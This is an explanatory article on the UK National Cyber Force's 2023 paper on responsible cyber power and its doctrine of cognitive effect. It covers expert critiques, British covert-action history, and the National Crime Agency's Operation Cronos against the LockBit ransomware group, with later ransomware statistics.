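# The UK National Cyber Force's "Responsible Cyber Power in Practice" (2023) and the doctrine of cognitive effect

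## The 2023 paper, the force that wrote it and its stated targets

The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) is the first public account of how Britain conducts offensive cyber operations, which change or destroy data on an adversary's computers. The British government created the National Cyber Force (NCF) in 2020 to carry out these operations, with staff from GCHQ, the civilian agency for signals intelligence and cyber security; the Ministry of Defence; and the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), which recruits and runs agents abroad. In the paper, the NCF commits itself to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. It also sets out a "doctrine of cognitive effect", under which it interferes with an adversary's technology to change what the adversary perceives, trusts and does.

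### Offensive operations, espionage and defence

The British government's definition, which *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) takes from the National Cyber Strategy of 2022, is "adding, deleting or manipulating data on systems or networks" to bring about a physical, virtual or cognitive effect. Officials and academics also call this a cyber effects operation. *The Ethics of Offensive Cyber* (Devanny, 2020) gives as examples knocking websites offline, disabling the computers on a network, shutting down a power grid, manipulating the centrifuges in a uranium enrichment plant and undermining an enemy's air defences. A real case like the centrifuge example is Stuxnet, an attack on Iranian nuclear facilities that The Economist, in *Cyberwarfare is all in the mind, says Britain* (2023), attributes to America and Israel.

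Espionage and offensive cyber operations differ in what the intruder does once inside a network. Someone who breaks into a mail server and copies the messages has collected information and left the server as it was. If the same intruder deletes the messages, or alters one so that the recipient turns up at the wrong place, the intrusion becomes an offensive operation. The early steps are much the same. General Sir Rob Magowan, who heads the British military's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, told Sky News in November 2026 that analysts study the adversary's network until they understand its architecture, and operators then produce an effect inside it. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported the interview in *Британія проводить наступальні кібероперації проти Росії, Китаю, Ірану та КНДР* (2026). An offensive cyber force therefore needs an intelligence agency to support it or to be part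 of it.

Cyber defence protects a country's own systems, while offensive operations act on the systems an adversary uses. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leads on defence. Some defensive work happens abroad, so location does not determine whether an activity is defensive or offensive. In "hunt forward" operations, as The Record explained in *British Army general says UK now conducting 'hunt forward' operations*, military specialists deploy to another country and look for malicious activity on the host nation's networks.

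### From GCHQ's earlier work to a single force

Britain ran offensive cyber operations long before it created the National Cyber Force (NCF). In 2023 the NCF claimed experience "stretching back over two decades", including disrupting terrorists' command and control, interfering with their propaganda, and supporting troops on the battlefield. In 2016 and 2017, according to The Economist, British operations against Islamic State hampered the group's communications and made its operatives distrust the orders they received.

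The government built the NCF on an earlier scheme, the National Offensive Cyber Programme. According to The Record's *UK says its offensive cyber operations are 'accountable, precise, and calibrated'*, the NCF's purpose was to consolidate offensive cyber work that British services had been doing separately. Its parent bodies now work under one command. GCHQ supplies global intelligence. The Ministry of Defence supplies operational and planning expertise, and its research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, adds scientific and technical skills. SIS brings experience in recruiting and running agents and in delivering clandestine technology, which is presumably most useful when a target's network can't be reached remotely.

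Defence and the intelligence agencies were each meant to provide roughly half of the staff. In April 2023 The Record reported that the force was not yet fully staffed, because people with the right skills were scarce across the military and the agencies. The National Cyber Force itself listed the skills shortage and the "very different cultures" of its parent organisations among its difficulties. Its commanders have so far come from both sides of the partnership. The first, James Babbage, had spent nearly 30 years at GCHQ, and Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, who succeeded him in October 2023, came from the armed forces.

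Soon after the force was created, Devanny, Dwyer and colleagues (2021) asked in *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* when, and for what purposes, a government should exploit the online weaknesses of others. The NCF gave no detailed public answer for its first three years.

### Publication in April 2023

*Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* was published on 4 April 2023 and is 28 pages long. One leader from each side of the partnership signed the foreword: Sir Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, and General Sir Jim Hockenhull, then head of UK Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for cyber. A month earlier, the government had promised to be as transparent as possible about the capabilities of the National Cyber Force (NCF) in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defence policy. In its press release, the NCF presented the paper as fulfilling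 that promise.

The day before the paper was published, GCHQ hosted a group of academic specialists in cyber conflict at Dartmouth House in Mayfair, but did not invite journalists. The next day, the NCF named its commander, Babbage, whose identity had been secret. An earlier Economist profile of the force, *Britain puts a new offensive cyber force at the heart of its defense*, had described him as a bespectacled GCHQ veteran in a beige blazer and withheld his name at the government's request. Babbage now gave the same magazine his first interview.

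Babbage used it partly to correct the image of offensive cyber. Less than a decade before, he told The Economist, even insiders "tended to think about offensive cyber as a red button", to press in the first hour of a war or in response to a provocation. Officials had helped to spread that idea. In December 2020 Devanny noted that senior defence sources had briefed the press on the possibility of turning off the lights in Moscow. Babbage described an NCF that works every day, mostly unnoticed, to influence the behaviour of people and small groups.

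The National Cyber Force (NCF) gave several reasons for going public, and wrote most about the need for consent at home. It said that Britain had traditionally kept this work highly secret, but that creating and funding a dedicated force made greater openness right, and that openness was a crucial part of securing its "licence to operate" with the public. It also wanted to encourage debate. Some of the intended readers were abroad. Fleming hoped the paper would give like-minded governments a benchmark for working towards shared values for the use of cyber operations, and Babbage spoke of helping "middle-ground states" to see a difference between British practice and that of Britain's adversaries.

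The last reason given, in the foreword's very guarded wording, is that openness "may also potentially contribute to deterrence". Later in the paper, the National Cyber Force concedes that there is limited evidence that cyber operations are a primary contributor to deterrence, and gives them a secondary or supporting role alongside other measures. It also complains that writers on the subject often fail to distinguish how to deter cyber attacks from whether the threat of a cyber attack can deter something else. Jason Healey, a former director of cyber policy at the White House, is more sceptical still. He told Newsweek, for *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026), that if governments were now talking openly about offensive operations in order to intimidate Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, "it's been long clear that doesn't work". He argued that few could doubt American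 ability after Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks of American intelligence files, and that those states responded by hurrying to match it.

### Categories of operation and stated targets

The NCF may act in the interests of national security, for the country's economic wellbeing, or to help prevent and detect serious crime. It sorts its operations into three broad categories.

- Countering terrorists, criminals and states that use the internet to do harm across borders. A terrorist group's propaganda channel would fall here.
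- Countering threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, that is, to whether data stays private, stays unaltered and stays within reach of the people who need it. These are threats to computer systems themselves, such as hacking groups, and the NCF acts against them alongside ordinary cyber security measures.
- Contributing to military operations and to British foreign policy.

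The categories overlap, since a hostile state can fall under all three. The list of targets is more informative. The table below lists what the National Cyber Force says it has done against each target, rather than what it could do.

| Target | Disclosed activity |
|---|---|
| Hostile states | Exposing their activities; disrupting networks and operational capabilities; countering disinformation; reducing the threat of outside interference in elections |
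| Advanced persistent threats (skilled, stealthy hacking groups, often working for a state) | Undermining the working methods of specific groups with the help of behavioural science, in support of the NCSC |
| Terrorists | Technical disruption of networks, combined with efforts to spread distrust and lower morale; countering radicalisation |
| Serious criminals | "A series of actions", with no further description |
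| Online child sexual abuse material | Removing large amounts of imagery from public parts of the internet and making the rest harder to find |
| Sanctions evasion | Disrupting connected activities, as part of the effort against weapons proliferation |
| Threats to British forces | Disrupting physical threats and hostile malware; protecting supply chains; sometimes sending cyber capabilities forward with a commander |

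Readers of the paper can easily confuse what the NCF has done with what it could do, because much of the description is conditional: an operation "might involve" cutting an adversary's communications at a critical moment, or operators "may" covertly contact a dangerous individual to talk them out of something. The past tense is mostly confined to about a page of examples, which name no operations or targets and give no dates. Elsewhere the paper names Russia and Iran as states that routinely attack others, but it does not identify either as the target of a particular British operation. The closest thing to a date is in the press release, where the NCF places its disclosed operations within "the last three years".

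The paper also gives no measured results. The NCF writes that it constrained the hacking groups for longer than in earlier operations, but it doesn't give either duration or name the groups. It gives no count for child abuse imagery. Readers can learn which problems the government thinks suitable for the NCF, but they can't check whether any operation worked. Several academics at the launch told The Record anonymously that the paper was a positive contribution, but that they regretted the lack of specific examples, both of operations and of the "strong ethical component" that the NCF says it builds into its planning.

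The NCF defends this reticence by arguing that adversaries who learn what happened to them can build better defences, and that those who remain unsure may be easier to unsettle. This is a plausible reason for silence about recent operations, but a weaker one for silence about old operations whose targets no longer exist, or about the total number of images removed.

### The force in late 2026

The NCF is now larger and more settled than when it published the paper. On 16 November 2026 King Charles III opened its permanent headquarters, Ribble House, near the Lancashire village of Samlesbury. Martin (2026) reports in *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force, UK's offensive hacking unit* that the government has committed £5 billion to the force through 2030. A third commander took over in September, according to Martin's *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* (2026).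 Officials had still not released the commander's name by the time the headquarters opened, although in 2023 they were open about who led the force.

The military structure around the NCF has also changed. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025, the government's reassessment of the armed forces, put new emphasis on cyber and on electromagnetic warfare, such as jamming radios and radar. The Ministry of Defence set out to combine the two in a single CyberEM Command, since renamed the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force.

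Senior officers have also begun to speak more bluntly. Magowan told Sky News that hostile states "need to be really clear that there's going to be a cost" to their cyber operations, and that imposing it was the NCF's job. That is a much more confident claim about deterrence than any in the 2023 paper. Asked whether the NCF was conducting offensive operations, he replied "Absolutely". Asked against whom, according to InternetUA's fuller account, he named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as threats to Britain that were active in cyberspace, but gave no details of any operation. Newsweek reported the interview as confirmation that Britain is attacking those four countries. That is a natural inference, but Magowan did not say it in his quoted answers.

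No newer doctrine has replaced the 2023 paper, which Martin was still citing in November 2026 as the NCF's account of its methods. The next official document likely to touch on the NCF's work is the National Cyber Action Plan, the government's strategy for defending the wider economy against hackers. It was first due by the end of 2025, but after several delays officials were aiming for 9 December 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*. Its contents are not public. People familiar with the plan expect it to follow a scheme that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, outlined in June: a "near space" of individual organisations defending themselves, a "mid space" of shared cloud and telecommunications infrastructure, and a "far space" of offensive action against adversaries, which is the NCF's area of work.

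The NCF has funded some of the debate it said it wanted. It funds the UK Cyber Effects Network, a group of researchers and practitioners run by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. It also funded the network's first book, a collection edited by MacColl and colleagues and published by RUSI in 2026. The book contains much of the most detailed recent argument about the 2023 paper. Neal-Hopes, then still the NCF's commander, wrote the foreword, and a serving NCF official who signs as "DW" wrote one of the seven chapters. The editors thank the NCF for its funding and its support throughout the process, and the book carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

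That arrangement calls for some caution, though the book does include criticism. Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos conclude in their chapter that the commitment to responsibility may limit what Britain can do in wartime, and DW thinks that some of the operating principles need reconsidering. Money for this kind of research is scarce, and American scholars, some with access to the agencies they study, dominate the field. Funding has not solved the harder problem, which MacColl and colleagues describe as "an almost complete lack of primary evidence" on operations by the NCF or any other British body. Monica Kello and Richard Harknett turned to a police operation, the National Crime Agency's action against the LockBit ransomware group, for the case study in their chapter on the doctrine of cognitive effect.

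## What "cognitive effect" means

A cognitive effect is a change in what an adversary perceives, trusts or decides. The National Cyber Force (NCF) gives the example of undermining an adversary's confidence in the data it receives, or in whether its information systems can work. The doctrine of cognitive effect is the NCF's claim about what such changes can achieve.

The NCF builds its definition from three techniques. Operators can make it harder for an adversary to acquire, analyse and use information. They can also limit its ability to communicate and coordinate, and damage its confidence in its technology and the information that technology provides. The NCF writes that together these techniques can give Britain an advantage, because they affect how an adversary sees its surroundings and leave it less able to plan and act. It adds that this fits existing British military doctrine, which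 combines different kinds of forces to affect an adversary's understanding, capability and willpower.

Only part of the definition concerns the mind. A gang will plan badly if its messages don't arrive, even if nobody's opinions have changed, and it will also plan badly if the messages arrive but its members no longer believe them. The NCF counts both as advantages under the same doctrine, but evidence that it stopped messages from arriving is not evidence that it made the gang doubt them.

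### The reasoning, step by step

The NCF doesn't set out its argument as a chain, but one can reconstruct it in four steps.

1. Adversaries depend on digital technology. The NCF argues for this with examples: armed forces use digital systems for command and for their weapons, terrorists use the internet to coordinate attacks, and ransomware gangs could not exist without it.
2. Operations can limit an adversary's information, its communications and its confidence in both. Here the NCF relies on its own experience, most of which is secret. Few people would dispute that hackers can interrupt a network. The NCF offers less support for the claim about confidence.
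3. These limits change how the adversary sees its situation and weaken its planning. The NCF writes only that its techniques "have the potential" to do this. The reasoning is plausible, but no named case accompanies it.
4. The adversary's behaviour changes in a way that helps Britain. The NCF states this as its objective and largely assumes that it follows from the other steps.

Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, objected to the last two steps within days of publication. In RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, a set of comments by six experts, she wrote that the doctrine rests on "untested and underspecified assumptions" about whether ambiguous and fragile cyber capabilities can move an adversary's behaviour in a desired direction. The direction is the difficult part, because a commander who no longer trusts incoming reports may postpone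 an attack, but may also attack before the reports get any worse, or delegate decisions to local officers who are harder for British intelligence to watch.

In his interview with The Economist, James Babbage, the NCF's first commander, said he had in mind the perceptions of decision-makers, and usually of quite small groups. In the past, he said, Britain had often expected military cyber attacks to be tactical, such as taking out a particular radar at a key moment, but they now seemed most useful for influencing enemy generals in their headquarters. It is easier to predict how a few well-studied people will react than how an army will, though the NCF has not shown publicly that it can predict either.

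### Why degrade a system that one could destroy

Denial stops a system from working, while degradation makes it work less well or less reliably over time. The NCF says it can often achieve the greatest cognitive effect through degradation, because "in some cases" an adversary can quickly replace a system that has stopped working altogether. The American strategists Harknett, Fischerkeller and Goldman called this a "bend-but-do-not-break" approach in *U.K. National Cyber Force, Responsible Cyber Power, and Cyber Persistence Theory* (2023). Babbage called it "tilting the playing field imperceptibly".

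The NCF also writes that the immediate technical effect of an operation may be short-lived, but an adversary's loss of confidence in its data or technology can often last longer. After repairing a machine, its owners may still not know why it failed or whether it will fail again, and the next ordinary fault may revive their doubt.

Suppose a smuggling ring arranges its shipments through one server, which carries 50 messages a day, or 2,800 over eight weeks.

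In the first version, an operator wipes the server. The ring replaces it in two days and loses 100 messages. The members all know that something serious happened and when. They change their passwords, resend what they lost and return to work. For the remaining 54 days, they have no particular reason to doubt the new server.

In the second version, the server keeps running for all eight weeks, but one message in 28 gets lost. The ring again loses 100 messages, so the technical damage is the same, but this time nobody knows which messages are missing. If the members confirm every message by some other route, at five minutes each, they spend about 233 hours checking. A driver who misses a pickup may blame the server, while the dispatcher blames the driver. Some members may keep checking after the fault has gone.

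The second operation does more harm only if the members see that something is wrong, fail to find the cause, and keep using the server anyway. If they replace the server in the first week, the operator gains little over wiping it. If they never notice the missing messages, they lose some shipments but no trust. An organisation with spare equipment and a good technician might find the cause or replace the server in less than eight weeks.

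Cognitive effects can also be too slow. A pilot who needs an air defence system to be silent for one night gains nothing from two months of growing doubt among its operators. Andrew Dwyer, a British academic who helped to write the conclusion to the collection by MacColl and colleagues, warns that the NCF could become too attuned to what works in peacetime competition, when a crisis or a war requires faster results. He also points to recent American operations, "from Caracas to Tehran", whose effects went beyond the cognitive and which public British thinking doesn't explain well. The NCF does allow for such cases, saying that exact timing is sometimes essential and that destructive operations remain an option where they are the most appropriate solution.

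### Ambiguity and the rule against avowal

The NCF's third supporting claim is that uncertainty about the cause makes the cognitive effect stronger. Its operations are covert, and it "sometimes" intends the adversary not to realise that a cyber operation caused the problem. Harknett and colleagues agree, and add that cyber operations suit this purpose especially well because a loss of function may be a technical glitch or a deliberate act. Computers fail on their own so often that an innocent explanation is always possible. Investigators inside the target organisation may have to consider faulty software, staff error, sabotage by an insider and an attack by a foreign government.

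For this reason, and to avoid helping adversaries defend themselves, the National Cyber Force generally does not avow (publicly admit to) particular operations. Babbage told The Economist that adversaries "aren't very good at identifying and attributing" British cyber activity, and that this was "quite a good thing".

The rule concerns particular operations, so General Magowan's broad admission in November 2026 didn't break it. Publicity about the doctrine may even help, because an adversary that has read about it has one more possible explanation for every fault on its network. The NCF doesn't make this argument itself.

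Ambiguity has a drawback, however, which Lonergan raised in her comments for RUSI. A state that wants to influence an adversary often has to send a signal, and a signal is hard to combine with deniability. If Britain wants a group of hackers to leave hospitals alone, the group has to connect its trouble with its attacks on hospitals. A run of unexplained faults may slow the hackers down, but they won't learn from it what they should stop doing. Ambiguity therefore suits the part of the doctrine about weakening an adversary's planning better than it suits the stated objective of changing the adversary's behaviour in a chosen way. Lonergan noted that the NCF does not discuss this trade-off. Not every cognitive effect depends on secrecy, though. The National Crime Agency publicised Operation Cronos, its action against LockBit.

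### Disruption, influence and deterrence

The NCF doesn't claim that all its work is cognitive. It says some operations simply aim to remove an adversary's ability to act, for example by preventing a terrorist group from publishing a piece of extremist media. The NCF may not be able to keep the group silent indefinitely, but silencing it at a key moment still gives an advantage. Such an operation succeeds even if the terrorists know exactly what has happened and think no differently afterwards. Dwyer sees a real danger that people will mistake cognitive effect for a condition of all cyber operations.

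Influence is harder to separate from the doctrine, although the NCF describes it under its own heading. NCF operators may contact hostile people directly online, or collect information about someone's activities and let that person know Britain has it. They may also covertly expose information to wider audiences, such as that a state is behind certain disinformation sites. The Economist gives the example of US Cyber Command, which sent messages to Russian hackers in 2018 to dissuade them from interfering in that year's midterm elections.

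All these methods work through the content of a message, whereas degradation works by making a tool unreliable. A warning has to reach the person it concerns and make sense to them, but an operator who degrades a server may want the victims to understand as little as possible. General Sir Jim Hockenhull, who co-signed the foreword to the 2023 paper, has told The Record that deterrence theory is stuck in the 1950s, and that it would be more useful to ask how adversaries are affected by knowing that someone is watching them. Such influence would be open or half-open, which is in tension with the preference for going unnoticed.

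Babbage, on the other hand, used "cognitive effect" to cover both methods. He criticised Russia for separating its propagandists from the hackers who disrupt Ukrainian computers, and said the British doctrine was about combining the two kinds of work. Neil Ashdown, a researcher who wrote the opening chapter of the book by MacColl and colleagues, reads the 2023 definition similarly, and infers from it that psychological operations carried out by cyber means are a regular part of British practice. The boundary in the NCF's text is therefore one of emphasis, and operators probably cross it often.

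Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens to retaliate. In deterrence by denial, it convinces the adversary that an attack would fail or would not be worth the effort. (This sense of "denial" is different from denying someone the use of a server.) Tim Stevens of King's College London, another of the experts in the RUSI commentary, argues that the NCF has rejected deterrence by punishment through cyber means, but that deterrence by denial is implicit in its approach because constant interference takes away an adversary's freedom to operate. He adds that the government's 2022 National Cyber Strategy had already admitted that its approach to deterrence "does not yet seem to have fundamentally altered the risk calculus for attackers".

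"Rejected" is slightly stronger than the NCF's own wording, which still allows cyber operations a supporting role in deterrence. But Stevens's distinction explains why a covert doctrine is hard to combine with threats. Attackers won't fear a punishment if they mistake it for a software fault, but they can still conclude from a long series of unexplained failures that an attack is not worth the effort.

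Magowan's 2026 statement that hostile states should expect "a cost" is closer to the language of punishment. Jason Healey, the former White House official who doubts that such warnings deter anyone, gave Newsweek a more mundane explanation for the new openness. He said that cyber is now a normal part of military operations, and that people talk about it to win bigger budgets and promotions, and so that politicians "can be seen to be doing something".

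### The claim of kinship with cyber persistence theory

The most ambitious attempt to place the doctrine came from the United States, where Richard Harknett, Michael Fischerkeller and Emily Goldman set out cyber persistence theory in a 2022 book. They argue that networked computers put states in constant contact, so somebody is always looking for a weakness to exploit and threatening to retaliate later is little use. In their view, a state becomes secure by seizing and keeping the initiative, which means continually finding its own weaknesses before others do and exploiting those of its adversaries. They think this applies to every state because it follows from how cyberspace is built. US Cyber Command calls its practical version "persistent engagement".

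The day after the NCF published its paper, Harknett and colleagues called it further validation of their theory. They had predicted that more states would adopt strategies of persistence, and they pointed to Britain, which was operating daily, linking its operations into campaigns, combining them with sanctions and other measures, and refusing to leave cyberspace uncontested. They contrasted this with the British cyber strategy of 2016, which used offensive capabilities as deterrent threats. They said Britain and America had reached the same conclusions independently, and described this as "a testament to the explanatory power" of the theory.

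The similarities are real, but it is doubtful that the NCF arrived at them independently. The same article describes the NCF's approach as based partly on its partners' experience, and the United States is its closest partner. The three were also judging their own theory, and Goldman was then a strategist at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

In the 2026 book edited by MacColl and colleagues, Ashdown accepts part of the comparison, since Britain and the United States both reject the analogy with nuclear weapons and believe in using cyber capabilities regularly instead of holding them in reserve. But he sees different aims. Cyber persistence theory concentrates on continuous action that makes an adversary's activities inconsequential, while the NCF emphasises subtle methods that change the adversary's behaviour. American doctrine also draws a firm line between cyber and information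 operations, which the British tend to blur. Ashdown doubts that a country of Britain's size could do what the theory requires, and thinks that British practice owes more to pragmatism and institutional compromise than to any theory.

The National Cyber Force writes that repeatedly targeting one adversary may at times be necessary, but that there may be situations where this "serves only to encourage the adversary to better protect itself". Conrad Prince, a former senior British intelligence official, sees a further difference here. He tentatively suggests that persistent engagement at its most extreme, with one operation after another against the same target, doesn't suit the British approach. He thinks money may be part of the reason. Britain can't rely on quantity, so it has to choose its targets and move between them.

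This warning also applies to the NCF's own preference for degradation, because operators have to interfere with the same adversary repeatedly to keep a system unreliable for weeks. Degradation is consistent with the warning only if the interference is ambiguous enough that the adversary does not recognise it, since a victim who blames the software has no reason to hire better defenders.

Goldman has since drawn the distinction more sharply. In the conclusion to the collection by MacColl and colleagues, she still says that Britain and America share a campaigning approach, but she says the American focus is on contesting malicious activity and setting conditions in cyberspace to thwart an adversary's plans, "rather than on cognitive effect". This is a substantial concession from one of the three people who claimed the NCF's paper for their theory. The two countries agree that cyber forces should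 work continuously and in campaigns, but on present evidence they don't agree that the adversary's perceptions should be the main target.

### An older British practice

Rory Cormac, a historian of covert action at the University of Nottingham, thinks the search for a new theory misses the point. In The Spectator's *Can we brainwash our enemies?* (2023), he called "doctrine of cognitive effect" a "pseudo-scientific phrase" that repackages old ideas. In the late 1940s, Prime Minister Clement Attlee spoke of using MI6 to inflict "pinpricks" on Russia and China, which Cormac compares with the NCF's carefully selected targets. Harold Macmillan, shortly before he became prime minister in 1957, wanted Britain to covertly disrupt hostile activities at their source. Cormac added in his comments for RUSI that Britain had an entire programme in the 1960s for covertly exposing information to sow confusion,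 exploit divisions and induce paranoia.

The methods included forged documents, invented resistance movements and fake think tanks, including one called the International Committee for the Investigation of Communist Front Organisations. Cormac writes in The Spectator that it didn't necessarily matter if the target discovered a forgery, because the discovery could send its intelligence service on a long hunt for moles: "Paranoia breeds paralysis." This is very close to the NCF's reasoning about ambiguity.

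The record of such operations is mixed. Cormac told The Economist about Operation Flitter, in which MI6 tried and failed to provoke a purge of the Soviet leadership in the 1950s. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, British intelligence officers regularly set members of the Irish Republican Army against each other, sometimes by starting rumours of plots between its factions. This long history shows that British officials have believed in these methods for generations, but it is weaker evidence that the methods work.

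Most of Cormac's cases also depend on planted information, so they are closer to what the NCF calls influence than to degradation. Ashdown's chapter for MacColl and colleagues gives a better example of the technical side. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's telegraph cables and prepared to exploit them in a crisis. When war began in 1914, it used those preparations to push adversaries onto less secure channels and make them unsure whether their communications were intact. Ashdown writes that none of this was decisive alone, but that the advantages accumulated for countries that combined it well with their military and diplomatic efforts.

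Both men suggest that cyberspace mostly adds reach and scale. An operator in Lancashire can interfere with a network on another continent without sending an agent there. Ashdown notes that access to someone's computer also gives an intruder many more options than intercepting a wireless message did, and that people now rely on technology in far more of their lives. An intruder today may be able to make an official doubt not just a letter, as a forger could in 1960, but also the calendar, the map, the payment system and the colleague at the other end of the call. Cormac warns that greater reach and scale are not the same as greater impact, and that it is still hard to tell what difference a pinprick operation has made.

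## Whether cognitive effects can be produced and measured

In her comments for RUSI, Erica Lonergan objected that the doctrine's effect on behaviour was untested and that deniability made signalling harder. The National Cyber Force (NCF) concedes part of the first point. In its 2023 paper, it writes that it may be relatively easy to tell whether a piece of technology is malfunctioning, but harder to measure how this affects the adversary's ability to achieve its objectives. Officials sometimes can't say definitively that a particular operation caused a particular outcome. The NCF's planning cycle ends with an assessment stage, and the force says it is working on new measures, which it doesn't describe, partly to show "an increasing return" on the government's investment.

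This admission is in tension with the NCF's claim that an adversary's loss of confidence can often outlast the technical damage. In its only published comparison over time, the NCF reports that it constrained the hacking groups for longer than before, and it credits behavioural science. But how long a group stays quiet doesn't show whether its members no longer trust their tools, are rebuilding servers or have a new assignment.

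### Friction and the spread of distrust

The most detailed attempt to explain how cyber operations produce cognitive effects is Monica Kello and Richard Harknett's chapter in the 2026 book edited by MacColl and colleagues. They argue that the doctrine works through friction, which they define as intentionally manipulating an adversary's environment to impede its normal functioning. They compare it to sabotaging the sprinklers before a football match against a team that relies on quick passing over wet grass. The team can still play, but its passes go astray and the players begin to doubt themselves.

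Friction acts at three levels. At the technical level, an operator interferes with machines or data, perhaps through what looks like a software update gone wrong. At the organisational level, staff must leave their normal work to isolate systems, close accounts and look for the cause. At the psychological level, friction affects what people believe and feel about their equipment, their procedures and each other.

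Kello and Harknett distinguish disruption, which the victim notices at once, from complication, which is subtler. They compare disruption to a spanner dropped into the works and complication to sand in the gears. They suspect that complication may do more psychological harm, because not knowing why things go wrong can frustrate people more than the failure itself.

Distrust then spreads from machines to people. Someone who can't explain a fault starts to wonder whether a colleague is incompetent or disloyal. That person watches colleagues more closely, notices more small incidents to brood over, and becomes more watchful still. Cooperation suffers and some people eventually leave. Shame adds to the damage in organisations of hackers, whose professional pride depends on not being hacked.

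This is a much fuller account than the NCF's, and each step is plausible. But most of the psychology behind it comes from research on suspicion, trust and morale in general or in ordinary workplaces, and staff in a military headquarters or a criminal gang may react differently. Kello and Harknett also note that people who blame someone for their troubles become angry and primed for confrontation or retaliation, so the effect could be the opposite of the one intended. Their theory explains how an adversary might lose trust, but is less clear about what the adversary will do next.

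### Operation Cronos

Their case study is Operation Cronos, the police campaign against LockBit. LockBit's ransomware locked victims' files, and its users stole data and threatened to publish it. A core team maintained the software and a website, while hackers known as affiliates paid to join, carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms. According to the National Crime Agency's summary of the campaign, *Operation Cronos*, LockBit was responsible for a quarter of ransomware attacks in the year before the police acted.

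Officers broke into LockBit's network and stayed there unnoticed for an extended period. On 20 February 2024 the National Crime Agency announced that it had taken over the system affiliates used to build attacks and the "leak site" where LockBit published stolen data. The agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* reports that it also obtained LockBit's source code and more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files, that 28 servers belonging to affiliates were taken down, that over 200 cryptocurrency accounts were frozen, and that arrests were made in Poland and Ukraine. Riehle's *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted* (2024) gives a total of 34 servers, probably because the agency's figure covers only affiliates' servers.

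The agency then used LockBit's own leak site to publish daily articles about the group for the rest of the week, with a countdown to the exposure of its leader, and it revealed the usernames of all 194 affiliates. On 7 May it named the leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and the United States also offered a reward of up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

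James Babbage, by then a director general at the National Crime Agency, told Kello and Harknett that the aim was to break trust between LockBit's owners and their programmers, affiliates and victims. Victims pay partly because they expect the criminals to delete the stolen data, but investigators found that LockBit did not routinely do so. Some of the unlocking tools it sold also didn't work.

The affiliates had reasons for doubt as well. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, 75 of the 194 affiliates never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 negotiated but apparently received nothing, so up to 114 had paid to join and earned no ransom. The agency also revealed that LockBit's leader had lied about enforcing the group's rules. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, he apologised and said he had expelled the affiliate responsible,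 but the affiliate stayed, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

By 7 May the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain by 73%. LockBit had put up a new leak site within a week of the takeover, but padded it with old victims and other groups' attacks.

### Distrust and its rival explanations

Kello and Harknett use Cronos to illustrate friction, but the doctrine did not formally guide the police who designed it. Much of the evidence for the case comes from the National Crime Agency's publications and interviews with its officials, who know the operation best but also have an interest in its reputation.

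They put great weight on the unmasking of Khoroshev, but the agency announced the 73% fall on the same day that it named him, so neither his exposure nor the sanctions can have caused it. The fall followed the seizures, the first arrests and the week of publicity in February. An affiliate who left in March may have stopped trusting LockBit, but may also have feared arrest or found that the control panel no longer worked.

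Sanctions could also explain what happened after May. In *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware Threat Resurgence*, the incident-response company Arete expects them to deter victims from paying, because a payment to LockBit may now break the law. A victim could refuse to pay for that reason even if it trusted LockBit to keep its promises. Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut* describes a later phase of Cronos that brought four more arrests and sanctions against affiliates. The arrests and sanctions could have weakened LockBit without changing how much its members trusted each other.

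We also learn little about ambiguity from Cronos. The officers hid while they gathered information, but when they acted they announced who they were and why. In Kello and Harknett's terms, the operation was mostly "spanner" and hardly any "sand". The publicity solved Lonergan's signalling problem, since every affiliate knew what the police wanted, but it required the police to give up deniability.

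LockBit's leader understood the signal but refused to obey it. "I felt like I was being hunted," he said in an interview that The Record published on 15 March 2024 under a headline about his vow to keep hacking. He added that the police wanted to damage his reputation "to make me stop working". His response illustrates the gap between perception and behaviour that Lonergan described.

### LockBit and its rivals since 2024

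Kello and Harknett make two strong claims about lasting effects. They write that LockBit "never recovered effectively" and, relying on an interview with a National Crime Agency official, that large and highly prolific groups like it "no longer exist". The table compares both claims with figures from Check Point, a cyber security company that counts the victims named on criminals' leak sites. These counts are imperfect because gangs exaggerate and victims who pay quickly may never be listed.

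| Quarter | LockBit's victims | Qilin's victims | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | At least 12, all in September | About 225 | 1,592 |
| January–March 2026 | 163 (fourth place) | 338 | 2,122 |
| July–September 2026 | Outside the top ten | 366 (first place) | 2,830 |

LockBit was nearly inactive for most of 2025. It gave affiliates a new version of its software in February, but Arete saw no incidents involving it all year. Another version followed in September, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* (2025) announced the group's return. The evidence was still thin, because Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers* (2025) reports that half of the first dozen victims had been hit with an older version, which anyone could have used after it leaked in 2022.

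The comeback became much clearer in early 2026, when LockBit listed 163 victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) called the comeback "confirmed". But Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026) reports that LockBit listed fewer victims in each successive quarter of the year and dropped out of the top ten. The claim that LockBit never recovered overlooks a real revival, though it describes the group's position in late 2026 fairly well.

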